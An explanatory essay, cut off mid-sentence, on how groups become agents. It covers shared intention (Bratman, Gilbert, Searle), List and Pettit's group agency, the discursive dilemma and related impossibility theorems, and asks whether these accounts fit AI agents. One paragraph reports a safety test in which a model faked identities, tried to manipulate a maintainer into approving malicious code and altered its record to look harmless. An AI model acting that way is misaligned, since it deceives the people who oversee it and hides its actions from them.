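# How Individual Agents Form a Collective Agent, and Whether the Accounts Apply to Humans and AI

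## What it means for a group to be an agent

A group agent is a group that has goals and makes choices of its own, beyond those of its members. People often talk about groups this way, as when they say that a court reaches a verdict, a firm enters a market, or a government changes its mind. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take such talk, and biologists face a similar question about animal bodies, which consist of cells whose distant ancestors lived alone. Engineers now have a practical reason to ask too, because they run AI systems in teams. Some hope that whatever holds human groups together will do the same for groups of AI systems, or for groups of AI systems and people.

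A crowd running for shelter is a group but not an agent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* takes this example from the philosopher John Searle. People are scattered about a park when it starts to rain, and each runs to the one shelter in the middle. The entry compares them with a dance troupe that makes exactly the same movements in the same park, so an observer who recorded only the movements could not tell the two scenes apart. The dancers are doing something together. The runners coordinate a little to avoid colliding, but each would run to the shelter even if the park were otherwise empty.

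A jazz band is harder to classify. In *Coordination and Consonance Between Interacting, Improvising Musicians*, Setzler and Goldstone (2020) had pairs of professional jazz pianists improvise under two conditions. In one, the pianists could adapt to each other. In the other condition, a pianist played over an existing recording, as in studio overdubbing, so adaptation could not be mutual. Mutual adaptation distinguishes a live band from the crowd, because what each pianist plays depends on what the partner has just played and affects what the partner plays next.

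The players need not have the same thing in mind, though. Schober and Spiro (2014), in *Jazz improvisers' shared understanding*, separated two experienced musicians who had never played together with a visual barrier, recorded them improvising three times on one jazz standard, and interviewed them separately. Two months later each player rated statements about the music, some his own, some his partner's and some from an expert listener. The two agreed more than chance would predict, but only to a moderate or low degree. *Musical coordination in a large group without plans nor leaders* studied a larger group with no agreed tune. It reports that the alignment of the musicians' intentions rose and fell in waves, but averaged 0.598 over the whole performance, compared with 0.599 when the order of events was scrambled. By contrast, *Emergent Shared Intentions Support Coordination During Collective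 Musical Improvisations* reports four experiments in which shared intentions (the states of mind, or relations between minds, that make several people's acts one joint action) arose during improvisation and improved coordination beyond what shared information alone achieved. The results are compatible if agreement comes and goes as the music develops, and either way a band can play together without holding one plan from start to finish.

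The company example comes from *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003). The employees own the company and must decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They have agreed that the sacrifice makes sense if the danger is serious, the measure is effective and the loss of pay is bearable. Three of them judge as follows.

| Employee | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
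|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If a chairperson takes a show of hands on each consideration and derives the decision from the results, the company gives up the pay rise even though every employee thinks it should not. Pettit admits that the example is stylised, but the procedure is an ordinary one. The policy comes from the way the employees' judgements combine. In the park, by contrast, a list of what each runner wants and believes explains everything about the crowd.

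### Agents and the intentional stance

Pettit (2023) describes an agent as a system that acts to bring about certain goals, whether fixed or flexible. Applying this to a group requires a way to tell whether a system has goals, and the most widely used one comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three strategies for predicting what a thing will do. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the thing's material make-up and the laws of physics. A cook does this when predicting what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material and assuming that the thing will do what it was built to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery, but the prediction fails if something stops the clock from working as designed, such as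 being filled with liquid helium.

The intentional stance is the strategy of treating a system as a rational agent to predict its behavior. The predictor works out what the system ought to believe, given its situation and what it has been exposed to, and what it ought to want, given its purpose. The predictor then expects it to do whatever best serves those wants in light of those beliefs. Dennett starts by assuming the system is perfectly rational and revises downward where the evidence shows it falls short. He ascribes to it the true beliefs that are relevant to its interests and that its experience has made available. False beliefs need a special explanation, such as a lie from someone the believer had good reason to trust.

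An agent is a system whose behaviour is well predicted by ascribing to it goals, beliefs and choices that serve those goals. A group agent is a group that meets this test as a whole, beyond its members meeting it individually. The more general term is a composite agent, which is an agent made up of other agents, whether those are people, cells or AI systems. Both the composite agent and its parts must meet the test.

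This definition is easy to meet. Dennett applies the strategy to chess computers, clams and thermostats, and he reports that an electrician explained lightning as wanting to find the best way to ground. One can fairly object that a definition that includes thermostats includes too much, but it isn't empty, because the strategy can fail. Dennett compares it with astrology. If horoscopes predicted some people's lives, those people would be "astrological systems", but as far as anyone knows there are none. He also requires behaviour that is "reliably and voluminously predictable", and treating a thermostat as an agent yields only about one prediction, which could be made just as well from its wiring. Agency in this sense therefore comes in degrees, and how well the strategy works for a given system is a matter of fact.

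The intentional stance gives only one correct prediction about the crowd, that it will end up in the shelter. If the shelter holds only half of them, an agent that wanted all its parts dry would send some elsewhere. The runners will each do whatever they think best, so it is more accurate to predict their behavior individually. Pettit's company, however, is easier to predict as a single agent. Somebody who polls the employees on the pay sacrifice will wrongly predict that the company rejects it, while treating the company as believing that the danger is serious, the measure effective and the loss bearable leads to the correct prediction that it accepts.

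A third predictor, who knew each employee's vote on each consideration and the rule for combining them, could also predict the company's behavior correctly without ascribing beliefs to it. One of the main disputes about the conditions for group agency is whether this makes talk of group agents dispensable. Others think Dennett's predictive test is too weak. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Hans Bernhard Schmid holds that a group mind would require its members to have a plural form of self-awareness. Dennett's test does not require this, and a system can pass it even if no one has settled whether the system feels anything.

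### Three meanings of collective identity

Writers on groups often use the phrase "collective identity", which conflates three questions. The first is about agency, and asks when a group counts as one agent. The second is about group identification, which is when a member thinks of the group as "we" in deciding what to do. The third is about persistence, and asks what keeps a group the same group while its members change.

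A group can be an agent even if none of its members identifies with it and it could not survive a change of members. Suppose three builders who are strangers to one another form a partnership to renovate a single house. They settle each question by voting on the relevant considerations and drawing the conclusion, so a client can predict the partnership's choices from its aims and earlier judgements. The partnership is an agent, but each builder is there for the fee and regards the other two as contractors, and their agreement ends the partnership if anyone leaves.

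Ten years later the three have become friends. They wound up the business long ago and no longer decide or do anything together, but they still say "we" when they drive past the house, so they have identification and nothing else. A company can have only persistence. If the three had registered a limited company and sold the shares, and the buyers had sold them on, the same company would still be on the register, even with no staff, no business, and shareholders who had never met and would not call it "we".

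Real groups usually mix the three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a graduate student in the United States whose rocket research the government funds in order to win the space race. His work serves the country's aim, but he cares about his career and his mortgage and not at all about the Soviet Union. The country, an enduring group, is pursuing a goal through a member who does not share it.

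Stoutland (2008) makes a related distinction between plural agents and collective agents. People become a plural agent just by doing something together, such as nailing up a board or playing a string quartet. A collective agent, such as a senate or a company, requires a history of practice and outlives particular members. Stoutland grants that the distinction is not sharp, and a quartet that replaces its cellist but keeps its name and repertoire seems to be a borderline case.

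Team spirit, consistent decisions and longevity are separate properties of a group, so evidence of one does not establish another. A survey that finds strong team spirit in a firm does not show whether the firm's decisions are consistent enough to predict using the intentional stance. And a firm may have lasted a century because its legal form is durable, regardless of how its employees feel about it.

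### Why a common goal does not secure cooperation

Whichever of these a group has, its members still have to do their parts, which may go against their own interests. In a social dilemma, each member does better by not cooperating, yet all do better if all cooperate. The standard model is the prisoner's dilemma, named after a story in which each of two suspects gets a lighter sentence by confessing, whatever the other does, although both would fare better if both kept silent.

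The same structure appears in ordinary joint work. Suppose two of the builders, Ana and Ben, share the proceeds of a job equally. Each builder who works hard adds 6 units to the proceeds, 3 for Ana and 3 for Ben, but the effort reduces that builder's own payoff by 4. The table gives Ana's payoff first and Ben's second.

| | Ben works hard | Ben slacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ana works hard | 2, 2 | −1, 3 |
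| Ana slacks | 3, −1 | 0, 0 |

If Ben works hard, Ana gets 3 by slacking and 2 by working. If Ben slacks, she gets 0 by slacking and loses 1 by working. She does better by slacking in both cases, and so does Ben. If each considers only their own payoff, both slack and get 0, when they could have gotten 2 each by working. A free rider is a member who benefits from cooperation without contributing to it, as Ben does in the upper right cell.

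The same arithmetic applies to a group of any size. Suppose one member's effort produces a benefit *b*, shared equally among *n* members, and places a burden *c* on that member alone. The dilemma arises whenever *b/n* < *c* < *b*, because the group as a whole gains from the effort but the member who makes it loses. If *b* = 6 and *c* = 4, a member of a pair receives a share of 3 and loses 1 on each effort. In a group of six, the share falls to 1 and the loss grows to 3.

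A group goal does not by itself change any of this. Ana and Ben both want the job to succeed, but the payoffs in the table already include that, since each gains 3 whenever either of them works. Ana would choose differently if she gave enough weight to Ben's gain relative to what she loses by working. If she values a unit for Ben at *w* of a unit for herself, her effort is worth 3 + 3*w* to her, which exceeds the 4 she loses only when *w* is greater than one third. In the group of six, the same calculation puts the threshold at three fifths. A partnership can have a goal even if its members give each other's gains too little weight to reach such a threshold, as the student in the space race plainly did.

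Besedeš, Deck and colleagues (2012) ran an experiment in which individuals contributed effort to a group with a common objective. They expected membership to encourage both free riding and a sense of responsibility to the others, and free riding proved stronger. Members of groups that did not collaborate cut their effort significantly. When members did collaborate, free riding did not harm the group's performance, and these groups outperformed both the non-collaborating groups and individuals working alone. They did statistically as well as their best member would have done alone. Both kinds of group had a common objective, so the objective cannot account for the difference between them.

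One response is team reasoning, in which a member asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do?" and then does her part of the answer. For Ana and Ben, that means working hard. A member who reasons this way has a reason to cooperate, but this doesn't explain what would lead her to reason this way.

### When an account of human groups transfers to AI

A language model is a neural network that has learned from a very large amount of text to predict how a text continues. The AI agents discussed here are programs that run a language model in a loop to work on a task. At each step, the program carries out the actions specified in the model's output, such as running code or sending a message, and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. Many agents can run at once on the same trained model, differing only in their instructions and in what each has read so far.

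There is a reasonable case for calling language models agents in Dennett's sense. *The Intentional Stance, LLMs Edition*, a forum post, argues that language models, unlike ordinary software, respond to feedback by changing how they approach a task, and that anyone who evaluates them by their behaviour can hardly avoid taking the intentional stance. This argument is based on the behaviour of single systems, so it does not show that cooperation among language models has the same explanation as cooperation among people.

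An account of human groups transfers to AI agents, or to humans and AI systems together, if the conditions it relies on hold for them. Similar behaviour is not enough, because, as in Searle's park example, runners and dancers can make identical movements for different reasons. The same problem arises in the prisoner's dilemma. Two agents that run from one model with the same instructions will tend to choose alike, so they may both cooperate without either thinking of the pair as "we". An account based on group identification would then fit the result but be the wrong explanation.

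How demanding the test is depends on the account. For example, fear of exclusion can explain cooperation in a village only if the members will meet again, remember who cheated, and lose something when excluded. An AI agent that keeps no memory once its task ends meets none of those conditions. An engineer could give it a lasting memory and a reputation that affects which tasks it receives. The account might then apply to agents of that design, though not to AI agents in general.

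Pettit's company requires much less of its members. They have to judge each consideration and accept the rule that combines the votes, which three AI agents could already do. But the group's conclusion departs from its members' conclusions only when different majorities support different considerations, and three copies of one model may agree on everything. They could then follow the procedure without ever producing the difference between group and members that made the company interesting.

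Groups that mix people and AI agents need to be examined separately, because a condition can hold among people and among AI agents but fail between them. People can punish a colleague who slacks by refusing to work with him again, and engineers could build AI agents whose rewards depend on one another in a similar way. But a person's refusal to work with an AI agent might not leave the agent worse off. The company Softmax uses the term "organic alignment" for agents coming to share the goal of a flourishing whole to which they belong. If that whole is to include people, organic alignment has to meet the condition between people and AI agents too.

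## Philosophical arguments about shared intention and group agents

Most philosophical work on joint action starts with two people. Suppose Ana and Ben, the two builders, are painting a house together. Two strangers hired separately might make the same brushstrokes on the same walls. Michael Bratman, Margaret Gilbert and John Searle disagree about what Ana and Ben have that the strangers lack.

### Three accounts of acting together

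In *A Planning Theory of Acting Together*, Bratman (2022) starts from how one person plans over time. Someone who plans to visit her sister in Boston next month may not yet know how she will get there from the airport, but the plan already constrains her. She has to buy a plane ticket, she can't buy one to Paris for the same days, and she has no reason to reconsider the trip unless she learns something new. Bratman calls these norms means-end coherence, consistency and stability. He argues that they are enough to produce joint action when two planners' intentions have the right content and are connected in the right way. For Ana and Ben, the conditions are as follows.

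- Each intends that they paint the house. "Paint" has a thin meaning here, which would also cover the two strangers, because otherwise the account would presuppose the joint action it is meant to explain.
- Each intends that they do so partly because of the other's intention. Bratman's example of what this excludes is a "joint" trip in which one traveller throws the other into the trunk of the car.
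- Each intends that their more detailed plans mesh and that each responds to what the other does. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the case of one painter who plans to paint the whole house green while the other plans to paint it all purple. Ana and Ben may start without having chosen a colour, but each must be disposed to settle on one that fits both plans.
- Each keeps the intention, other things equal, if and only if the other does. Perhaps neither would enjoy the job alone, or neither can move the ladder alone, or they have exchanged promises.
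- All this is out in the open, so that each has evidence of the other's intentions. The full version of this openness is common knowledge, in which each knows, knows that the other knows, and so on.

One objection is that Ana can't intend that *they* paint the house, because she doesn't control Ben's half. Bratman replies that if Ben will keep his intention as long as she keeps hers, she can be confident that her intention will lead to the joint result. Ben's participation is also part of what she intends, so if he needs someone to hold the ladder, means-end coherence gives her a reason to hold it. Ana and Ben can have different motives for painting. Bratman claims only that his conditions are sufficient for shared intention, and he allows that other psychological mechanisms could also produce it.

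Gilbert thinks this leaves out what the two owe each other. In *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (Gilbert, 2022), Marta and José are walking to the bank when José suddenly stops. Marta is in a position to demand that he continue and to rebuke him for stopping, but a bystander is not obviously in that position. If José says he is going home, she may feel that he should have asked her first. In Bratman's account, José is irrational if he keeps the shared intention and knowingly acts against it, but he has not thereby wronged Marta.

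Gilbert explains Marta's standing to rebuke José by their joint commitment. The parties to a joint commitment create it together by openly expressing their readiness for it under common knowledge, and none can cancel it alone. Two people have a collective goal when they are jointly committed to endorse that goal "as a body", meaning that their combined actions should imitate those of a single endorser. Through the joint commitment, Marta helped determine what José ought to do, so when she tells him to keep walking, she is demanding something that is, in a sense, hers.

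Bratman agrees that people who act together usually have obligations to each other, but he thinks the obligations come from elsewhere, such as promises or ordinary courtesy. He imagines a string quartet whose members have all been reading Ayn Rand and insist that they owe one another nothing. They can still play together, because their plans mesh and each listens to the others. He also asks whether obligations arise when one party has coerced or deceived the other, or when the two are torturing someone. Gilbert accepts that they can. A review of her *A Theory of Political Obligation* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* describes this as perhaps her most startling claim, that joint commitments create genuine obligations even under coercion and for immoral goals. She softens the claim by distinguishing these obligations from moral ones. Each of two robbers may have the standing to demand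 that the other carry on, though morally neither should make the demand or obey it.

The accounts also disagree about insincere partners. Suppose Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway to the bank, and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert says that reaching the bank is still their collective goal. They share no intention under Bratman's conditions, because neither intends for them to get there. Bratman's answer is more useful for predicting where they will end up, while Gilbert's is more useful for deciding whether either may object to the other's conduct.

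In *Creature Construction and the Morality of Shared Agency*, her reply to Bratman, she also argues that because a person can cancel a personal intention at will, a structure made only of personal intentions has a stability problem unless these intentions are of some new kind. Bratman's requirement that each intention depend on the other partly answers this, but it doesn't stop Ana from changing her mind first. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes, however, that some people find it implausible that nobody may leave a joint activity without the others' agreement. Gilbert allows for background understandings here. For example, two acquaintances who fall into step on Fifth Avenue may understand that they are walking together only as long as it suits them both.

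Searle rejects Bratman's strategy of building shared intention from individual intentions. In *Collective Intentions and Actions* (Searle, 1990), he argues that intentions of the form "we intend" are primitive, meaning they can't be analyzed as "I intend" plus beliefs about others. His counterexample to an earlier reductive analysis by Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller, as the Stanford Encyclopedia reports it, is a class of business graduates who have read Adam Smith. Each intends to help humanity by pursuing his own interests and believes that his classmates will do the same. They satisfy the analysis but aren't acting together. The example doesn't obviously work against Bratman, whose conditions also require meshing plans and mutual responsiveness.

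Searle does explain one-sided cases. I may push a stalled car with the thought "we are pushing the car" when the other person is only stretching his calves before a run, or when I am hallucinating him. My attitude is cooperative though no one is cooperating with me. But Searle says little about how different people's we-intentions must fit together, and Zaibert, in *Collective Intentions and Collective Intentionality*, objects that Searle explains at best collective actions, not collective intentions. Butterfill (2025) suggests that philosophers are wrong to treat the rival strategies as descriptions of one thing, because each correctly describes some phenomena that the others can't. That seems right about the quartet and the walk to the bank, where different things need explaining.

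### Groups with attitudes of their own

None of this yet shows how a large organisation could be an agent. Bratman sets larger groups aside, and Shapiro argues that accounts designed for duets and house painting cannot explain "massively shared agency" such as Wikipedia.

Christian List and Philip Pettit start with the group in *Group Agency* (2011). They define an agent as something that has states representing how things are, states specifying how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on the two together. A group is an agent when its organisation gives it all of these. It must also keep its attitudes reasonably consistent. Simple majority voting can't guarantee this, because members whose own views are consistent can still produce majorities for inconsistent conclusions. Pettit's company avoids this problem through its voting procedure, so its attitudes depend entirely on its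 members' contributions but need not match theirs on any particular question.

Shared intention is not enough to make a group an agent. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) gives the examples of workers on strike and villagers who cooperate to provide a public good. They may share intentions, but the agents are still the individuals.

List argues that group agents are real because social science can't do without them. Economists model firms as rational actors, and international relations scholars do the same with states. If we can't explain what a firm does without ascribing goals and beliefs to it, he says, we are provisionally justified in thinking it has them. This goes further than Dennett's test, because List treats successful prediction from the intentional stance as evidence of agency rather than as what agency consists in.

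### Individualist objections

Several philosophers reply that only individuals act. *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (Fourie, 2026) describes two of their arguments. Soon after the Second World War, when commentators were debating the guilt of the German people, H. D. Lewis argued that respect for individual dignity requires us to hold only individuals responsible. He thought talk of collective agency was at most shorthand for a sum of individual acts. Manuel Velasquez later argued that a corporation carries out intentions that originate in its members. In his view, a person's intentions literally exist in a conscious mind, while a corporation has only "as if" intentions.

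List replies to Lewis that contributing to an action is different from being its author. A member is responsible for what the group does only to the extent that he knowingly enacted it, authorised it or designed the organisation that produced it, and these shares of responsibility may add up to less than the harm seems to warrant. List uses Pettit's example of the *Herald of Free Enterprise*, a ferry that sank in the English Channel in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found sloppiness throughout the company, yet no one bore what seemed an adequate degree of legal responsibility. He admits that such a gap doesn't prove that the company was responsible, since nobody is responsible for the damage a hurricane does either. The company must also qualify, on separate grounds, as the kind of thing that can be responsible. Velasquez would deny that it does, and the disagreement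 is then about whether responsibility requires a conscious mind.

Kirk Ludwig's objection is about language. In *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, he agrees that collective intentional behaviour is more than a sum of individual behaviour. But according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, he thinks that "we painted the house" doesn't refer to an extra agent called "we". The sentence means that each member of the group was an agent of the same event. This analysis works well for Ana and Ben, and it removes one reason for believing in group minds. It helps less with Pettit's company. Even if every employee is an agent of the decision, we would still need the company's judgements on the considerations to explain why it decided against every employee's view.

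*The Intentional Synchronization of Individuals* (Spiegel, 2026) makes a broader attack. It contrasts List and Pettit with the psychologist Michael Tomasello, who explains human cooperation through capacities that evolved in individuals. According to Tomasello, early humans who had to hunt together learned to pursue a joint goal, with each hunter knowing both their own role and their partner's. Chimpanzees also hunt in groups, but he thinks each wants the prey for itself. Much later, as human groups grew, shared conventions let strangers coordinate without arranging things in person. Tomasello sometimes speaks of a "we" or a plural agent, but Spiegel takes this as shorthand for individuals who have synchronised their intentions.

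She concludes that List and Pettit show only that talk of group agents is convenient. She points out that the laws of thermodynamics are also simpler than a statistical description of every particle, yet they reduce to it. When majority voting gives an inconsistent result, she would rather say that the group has failed to form, or that its members have agreed to accept some output, than introduce a group mind to repair the inconsistency.

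The thermodynamic comparison can be used against Spiegel, because physicists who accept the reduction still think gases have a temperature. Spiegel and List both defer to the best available scientific theories about what exists. They disagree about whether it matters that a theory mentioning only individuals could *in principle* replace one that mentions firms. Spiegel thinks this replacement is possible, though complicated, while List's argument depends on what explanations currently require. Nobody has carried out the replacement for a large firm, so List has the better case for now, though it is provisional by his own account. Someone who only wants to predict a company's behavior can use Dennett's test without resolving this disagreement.

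Spiegel's argument about punishment is harder to answer. She notes that when an American regulator fined Facebook about five billion dollars over privacy violations, nothing determined who would bear the loss. An employee who knew nothing of the violations might have lost his job when profits fell. This is a good reason to pursue the responsible individuals as well, and List and Pettit agree that they can be held responsible. But it doesn't show that the company wasn't an agent, since punishing an agent can also harm bystanders.

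### What each account requires of an AI member

The accounts were written about people, apart from List's, and they differ in how much they require of an individual member.

| Account | What a member needs | Consciousness? | Standing to owe and to blame? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Intentions about the joint act, meshing plans, mutual responsiveness | Not among the conditions | No |
| Gilbert | Readiness for a joint commitment, openly expressed | Not among the conditions | Yes |
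| Searle | A we-intention | Yes | Not among the conditions |
| List and Pettit | A part in a procedure that gives the group consistent attitudes | No | No, unless the group's responsibility depends on that member |

Bratman's conditions concern what intentions do, so an engineer can check for them in AI agents. Suppose one agent is writing a database and another is writing the program that reads it. The engineer could change the database format and see whether the second agent revises its plan, or withdraw one agent and see whether the other keeps going. The agents' intentions may well not depend on each other, for example if each agent works only because the same user told it to. Bratman's theory would then give no reason to think that they share an intention, though it wouldn't rule this out, because his conditions are only sufficient.

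Gilbert's account is harder to apply. A language model can easily produce the words "I'm ready", but it is unclear whether it thereby expresses readiness or only appears to. The parties must also have obligations to each other. A person who closes a chat window halfway through a task does not usually ask for the system's concurrence, and few people would think the system had the standing to rebuke them. This may mean that there was no joint commitment. Or there might be one with a one-sided background understanding, since Gilbert allows a party to make clear at the outset that she is ready to rescind the commitment whenever the other is. In that case the AI system would have agreed in advance to the user's leaving, though it would still have to be capable of agreeing.

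Searle's account excludes today's AI systems unless they are conscious. Kaufmann's *Self-in-a-Vat* reports Searle's view that agency logically requires a conscious self that can initiate actions. Yet a person could have a we-intention towards an AI system, just as I can towards the man stretching beside the stalled car. Somebody who says "we wrote this report" about work done with a chatbot may be sincere and have the cooperative attitude Searle describes, even if the chatbot does not share it.

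List and Pettit require the least of an individual member, because the attitudes must belong to the group. An AI agent that casts votes need not understand the group's purpose.

### Group agents and AI systems compared

List thinks group agents and AI systems are similar enough that a group agent can count as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people and rules as its hardware instead of electronics. Both are non-human agents that can make consequential decisions, so both can cause harm for which no individual seems sufficiently responsible. He says a company's attitudes are made up of its members' attitudes, whereas the designers and operators of an AI system only cause its behavior, which makes them more like parents of an adult child than employees of a firm.

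List considers an entity fit to be held responsible if it can make normative judgements and respond appropriately to them, has access to the information those judgements need, and has control over its choices. Companies can meet these conditions through ethics committees and compliance departments, and he sees no reason in principle why an electronic system could not. But having goals isn't enough, since animals have goals and we don't hold them responsible.

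Since List wrote in 2021, language models have become able to discuss right and wrong at length, but this ability satisfies at most part of his condition on moral agency. Fourie cites a report by the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute on cybersecurity tests of Anthropic's model Mythos 5. The model created fake identities, tried to manipulate a software maintainer into approving malicious code and, when challenged, altered its earlier activity to make it look harmless. A system that can explain why deception is wrong, but deceives when that serves its task, is not responding appropriately to the judgement that deception is wrong.

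Even a responsible AI system would not automatically matter morally for its own sake. List distinguishes rights we grant because they are useful, such as a university's right to sign contracts, from rights an entity has because it is intrinsically important. He would grant companies and AI systems the first kind when this serves people and perhaps other living creatures. The second kind requires at least the potential for subjective experience. He thought companies and the AI systems of the time lacked this potential because they do not integrate information as a mammal's cortex does. This argument relies on integrated information theory, one particular theory of consciousness, so someone who rejected that theory would need another reason.

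### Blame for what a mixed group does

Suppose that two loan officers and three AI agents assess applicants in a lender's office. The five vote on income, debts and reliability, and a rule turns the votes into a decision. The office wrongly refuses a loan, although both officers voted carefully and no one could have foreseen the agents' error.

Under List's conditions, the office could be blameworthy even if none of the AI agents is. It would need access to its own records, the power to change the rule and some way to judge whether its refusals were fair. The two officers might supply all of this by hearing appeals. List answers the objection that an organisation responds to moral reasons only because its human members do by saying that any mechanism will do, as long as the organisation as a whole responds. But if the lender replaced the officers with two more AI agents that could not assess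 an appeal on its merits, the office would no longer be fit for blame, even though it might make the same decisions.

List and Fourie both cite Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä, who deny that either robots or collectives can be morally responsible, so on their view combining robots into a collective would not make a responsible agent. In *Agents without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that agency is something people attribute to one another and to things in particular social settings, rather than a property that a system has to some degree. They warn that calling AI models agents could help companies shift blame onto them. The lender, for example, might say that its AI agents had refused the loan and treat the matter as closed. List shares this worry and insists that legal personhood for an AI system would not excuse its owners or operators, just as incorporation does not excuse a company's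 directors.

Fourie proposes separating legal from moral agency. An entity such as a corporation can have legal duties without the inner motives that moral agency requires. He classes the legal agency of an individual AI system as controversial, and the moral agency of non-human collectives as contested. He counts a collective as human only when it consists of human individuals, so a mixed group is non-human in his typology. The lender's office would then be in the same category as a corporation, and a court could hold it liable without deciding whether it was a moral agent.

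Liability doesn't settle Spiegel's question of who pays. The AI agents have no wages to lose, so a fine would fall on the owners and perhaps on the two officers, who had done nothing wrong. For cases where AI systems can't be made responsible agents, List suggests strict liability, under which the owners or operators pay for the harm whether or not they were at fault. The owners could insure against this liability, and the applicant would receive compensation without anyone having to show that the officers or the AI agents were to blame.

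## Mathematical results on agents made up of agents

List and Pettit count a group as an agent only if it keeps its attitudes reasonably consistent. Whether any rule for combining members' views can achieve this consistency is a mathematical question, and similar questions arise about combining their goals.

### Consistent judges and an inconsistent court

In an example from the legal scholars Kornhauser and Sager, a court of three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. By law, he is liable if and only if the contract forbade a certain act (*p*) and he did it (*q*). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* gives the following votes.

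| | *p* | *q* | *p* and *q* (liable) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but if the court adopts the majority view on every question, it holds that the contract forbade the act and that the defendant did it, yet that he isn't liable. This is the discursive dilemma. The defendant loses if the court votes on *p* and *q* and derives the verdict from the results, as the employees in Pettit's example did with their pay rise, but he wins if the court votes only on the verdict.

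A group can run into the same trouble without considering the questions together. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, imagine a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If a majority votes no, the party may have a budget that doesn't add up, even though each member's own budget does.

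### The impossibility theorem

Other rules besides majority voting have this problem. List and Pettit consider any group of two or more people who make judgements on at least *p*, *q*, "*p* and *q*" and the denial of "*p* and *q*". They look for a rule that turns the members' judgements into the group's and meets three conditions.

- *Universal domain.* The rule works for every combination of individual views, provided each member's own views are rational.
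- *Anonymity.* It makes no difference who holds which view. If two judges swap their votes, the court's judgements stay the same.
- *Systematicity.* The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on the members' judgements on that proposition, and in the same way for every proposition. If a simple majority is enough to accept *p*, it is enough to accept *q* or "*p* and *q*".

The group's judgements must also be rational in the same way as each member's. They must be complete (for every proposition, the group accepts either it or its denial), consistent (the group never accepts both), and deductively closed (the group accepts whatever follows from what it has accepted). According to the theorem, no rule satisfies all of these requirements.

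The court's votes are enough to prove the result for three members. Anonymity and systematicity together mean that only the number of supporters counts, so the court must treat propositions with equally many supporters alike. Two judges accept *p*, two accept *q*, and two accept the denial of "*p* and *q*", so the court must accept all three or none. If it accepts all three, it must also accept "*p* and *q*" by closure, but it has accepted the denial. If it accepts none, it must accept "*p* and *q*" by completeness, and then *p* by closure, but it has not accepted *p*. Adding pairs of judges, one who accepts both premises and one who rejects both, extends the argument to any larger odd number. With an even number, "*p* and *q*" and its denial can have equal support, so the group must accept both or neither.

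Systematicity is the most debatable condition, because a group might reasonably want different rules for different questions, but allowing this doesn't help much. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a later theorem by Franz Dietrich and List that replaces systematicity with the weaker requirement that the group's judgement on each proposition depend only on the votes on that proposition. It also replaces anonymity with the requirement that the group accept whatever all its members accept. For a sufficiently rich set of propositions, including the court's, the only rules that meet the revised conditions are dictatorships, in which the group always adopts the views of one particular member. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem about combining preferences, at least for rankings without ties, follows from this result.

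### Ways out and their costs

Real courts reach verdicts, so they must give up one of the conditions. The court that votes on *p* and *q* and derives the verdict from the results gives up systematicity, because it ignores the majority's view on liability. List and Pettit point out that its members must also agree on which propositions are the premises. Someone who finds the conclusion easier to judge than the premises may want to reason backwards from it. The procedure also gives judges a reason to vote insincerely. Judge 2, for example, thinks the defendant isn't liable, and she can get that verdict by pretending to reject *p*.

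A second option is to restrict the views that the rule has to handle. Suppose the members can stand in a line so that, on every proposition, all those who accept it are on one side of all those who reject it. If their number is odd, the majority agrees with the middle person on everything, so the group is as consistent as she is. The three judges can't form such a line. Judge 3 is alone in rejecting *p*, Judge 2 is alone in rejecting *q*, and Judge 1 is alone in finding the defendant liable. Anyone who is alone on a proposition must stand at an end of the line, and only two of the three judges can do that. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but it isn't guaranteed to.

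Giving up anonymity means giving someone special authority. List and Pettit think many companies do this implicitly by letting directors keep the company consistent, though shareholders can revolt. The directors need not decide everything and could step in only when the members' votes conflict.

The group could also leave some questions open. With *k* questions, it could accept only the propositions that more than (*k* − 1)/*k* of its members accept. Fewer than 1/*k* of the members would then reject any given accepted proposition, so at least one member would accept them all. Since her views are consistent, the accepted propositions are too. The court has three questions, so a proposition would need more than two thirds of the votes, which means all three judges. No proposition has that much support, so the court would decide nothing. The other two options are to tolerate contradictions or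 to refuse to draw conclusions, and List and Pettit reasonably dismiss both as too irrational to guide action.

Computer scientists face a similar problem when they merge databases that contradict each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that their methods have led to "distance-based" rules for groups, which select the consistent set of judgements closest to the members' votes. If distance is the total number of disagreements with the judges' votes, such a rule doesn't settle the case either. The three judges' own sets of views tie at four disagreements each, and rejecting everything has five.

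The dilemma also depends on the judgements being yes or no. If the court instead averages the judges' confidence, counting yes as 1 and no as 0, it gets two thirds for *p*, two thirds for *q* and one third for "*p* and *q*". These probabilities are consistent, but the dilemma returns when the court has to turn them into a yes-or-no ruling.

### Harsanyi's theorem and members who disagree about the facts

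An agent also needs goals, and here the basic theorem is more encouraging. A utility function gives each outcome a number. An agent maximises expected utility if it chooses the option with the highest average utility, weighting each possible outcome by its probability. The economist John Harsanyi proved in 1955 that if every member of a group maximises expected utility, the group does too, and the group respects unanimity, then the group's utility is a weighted sum of theirs:

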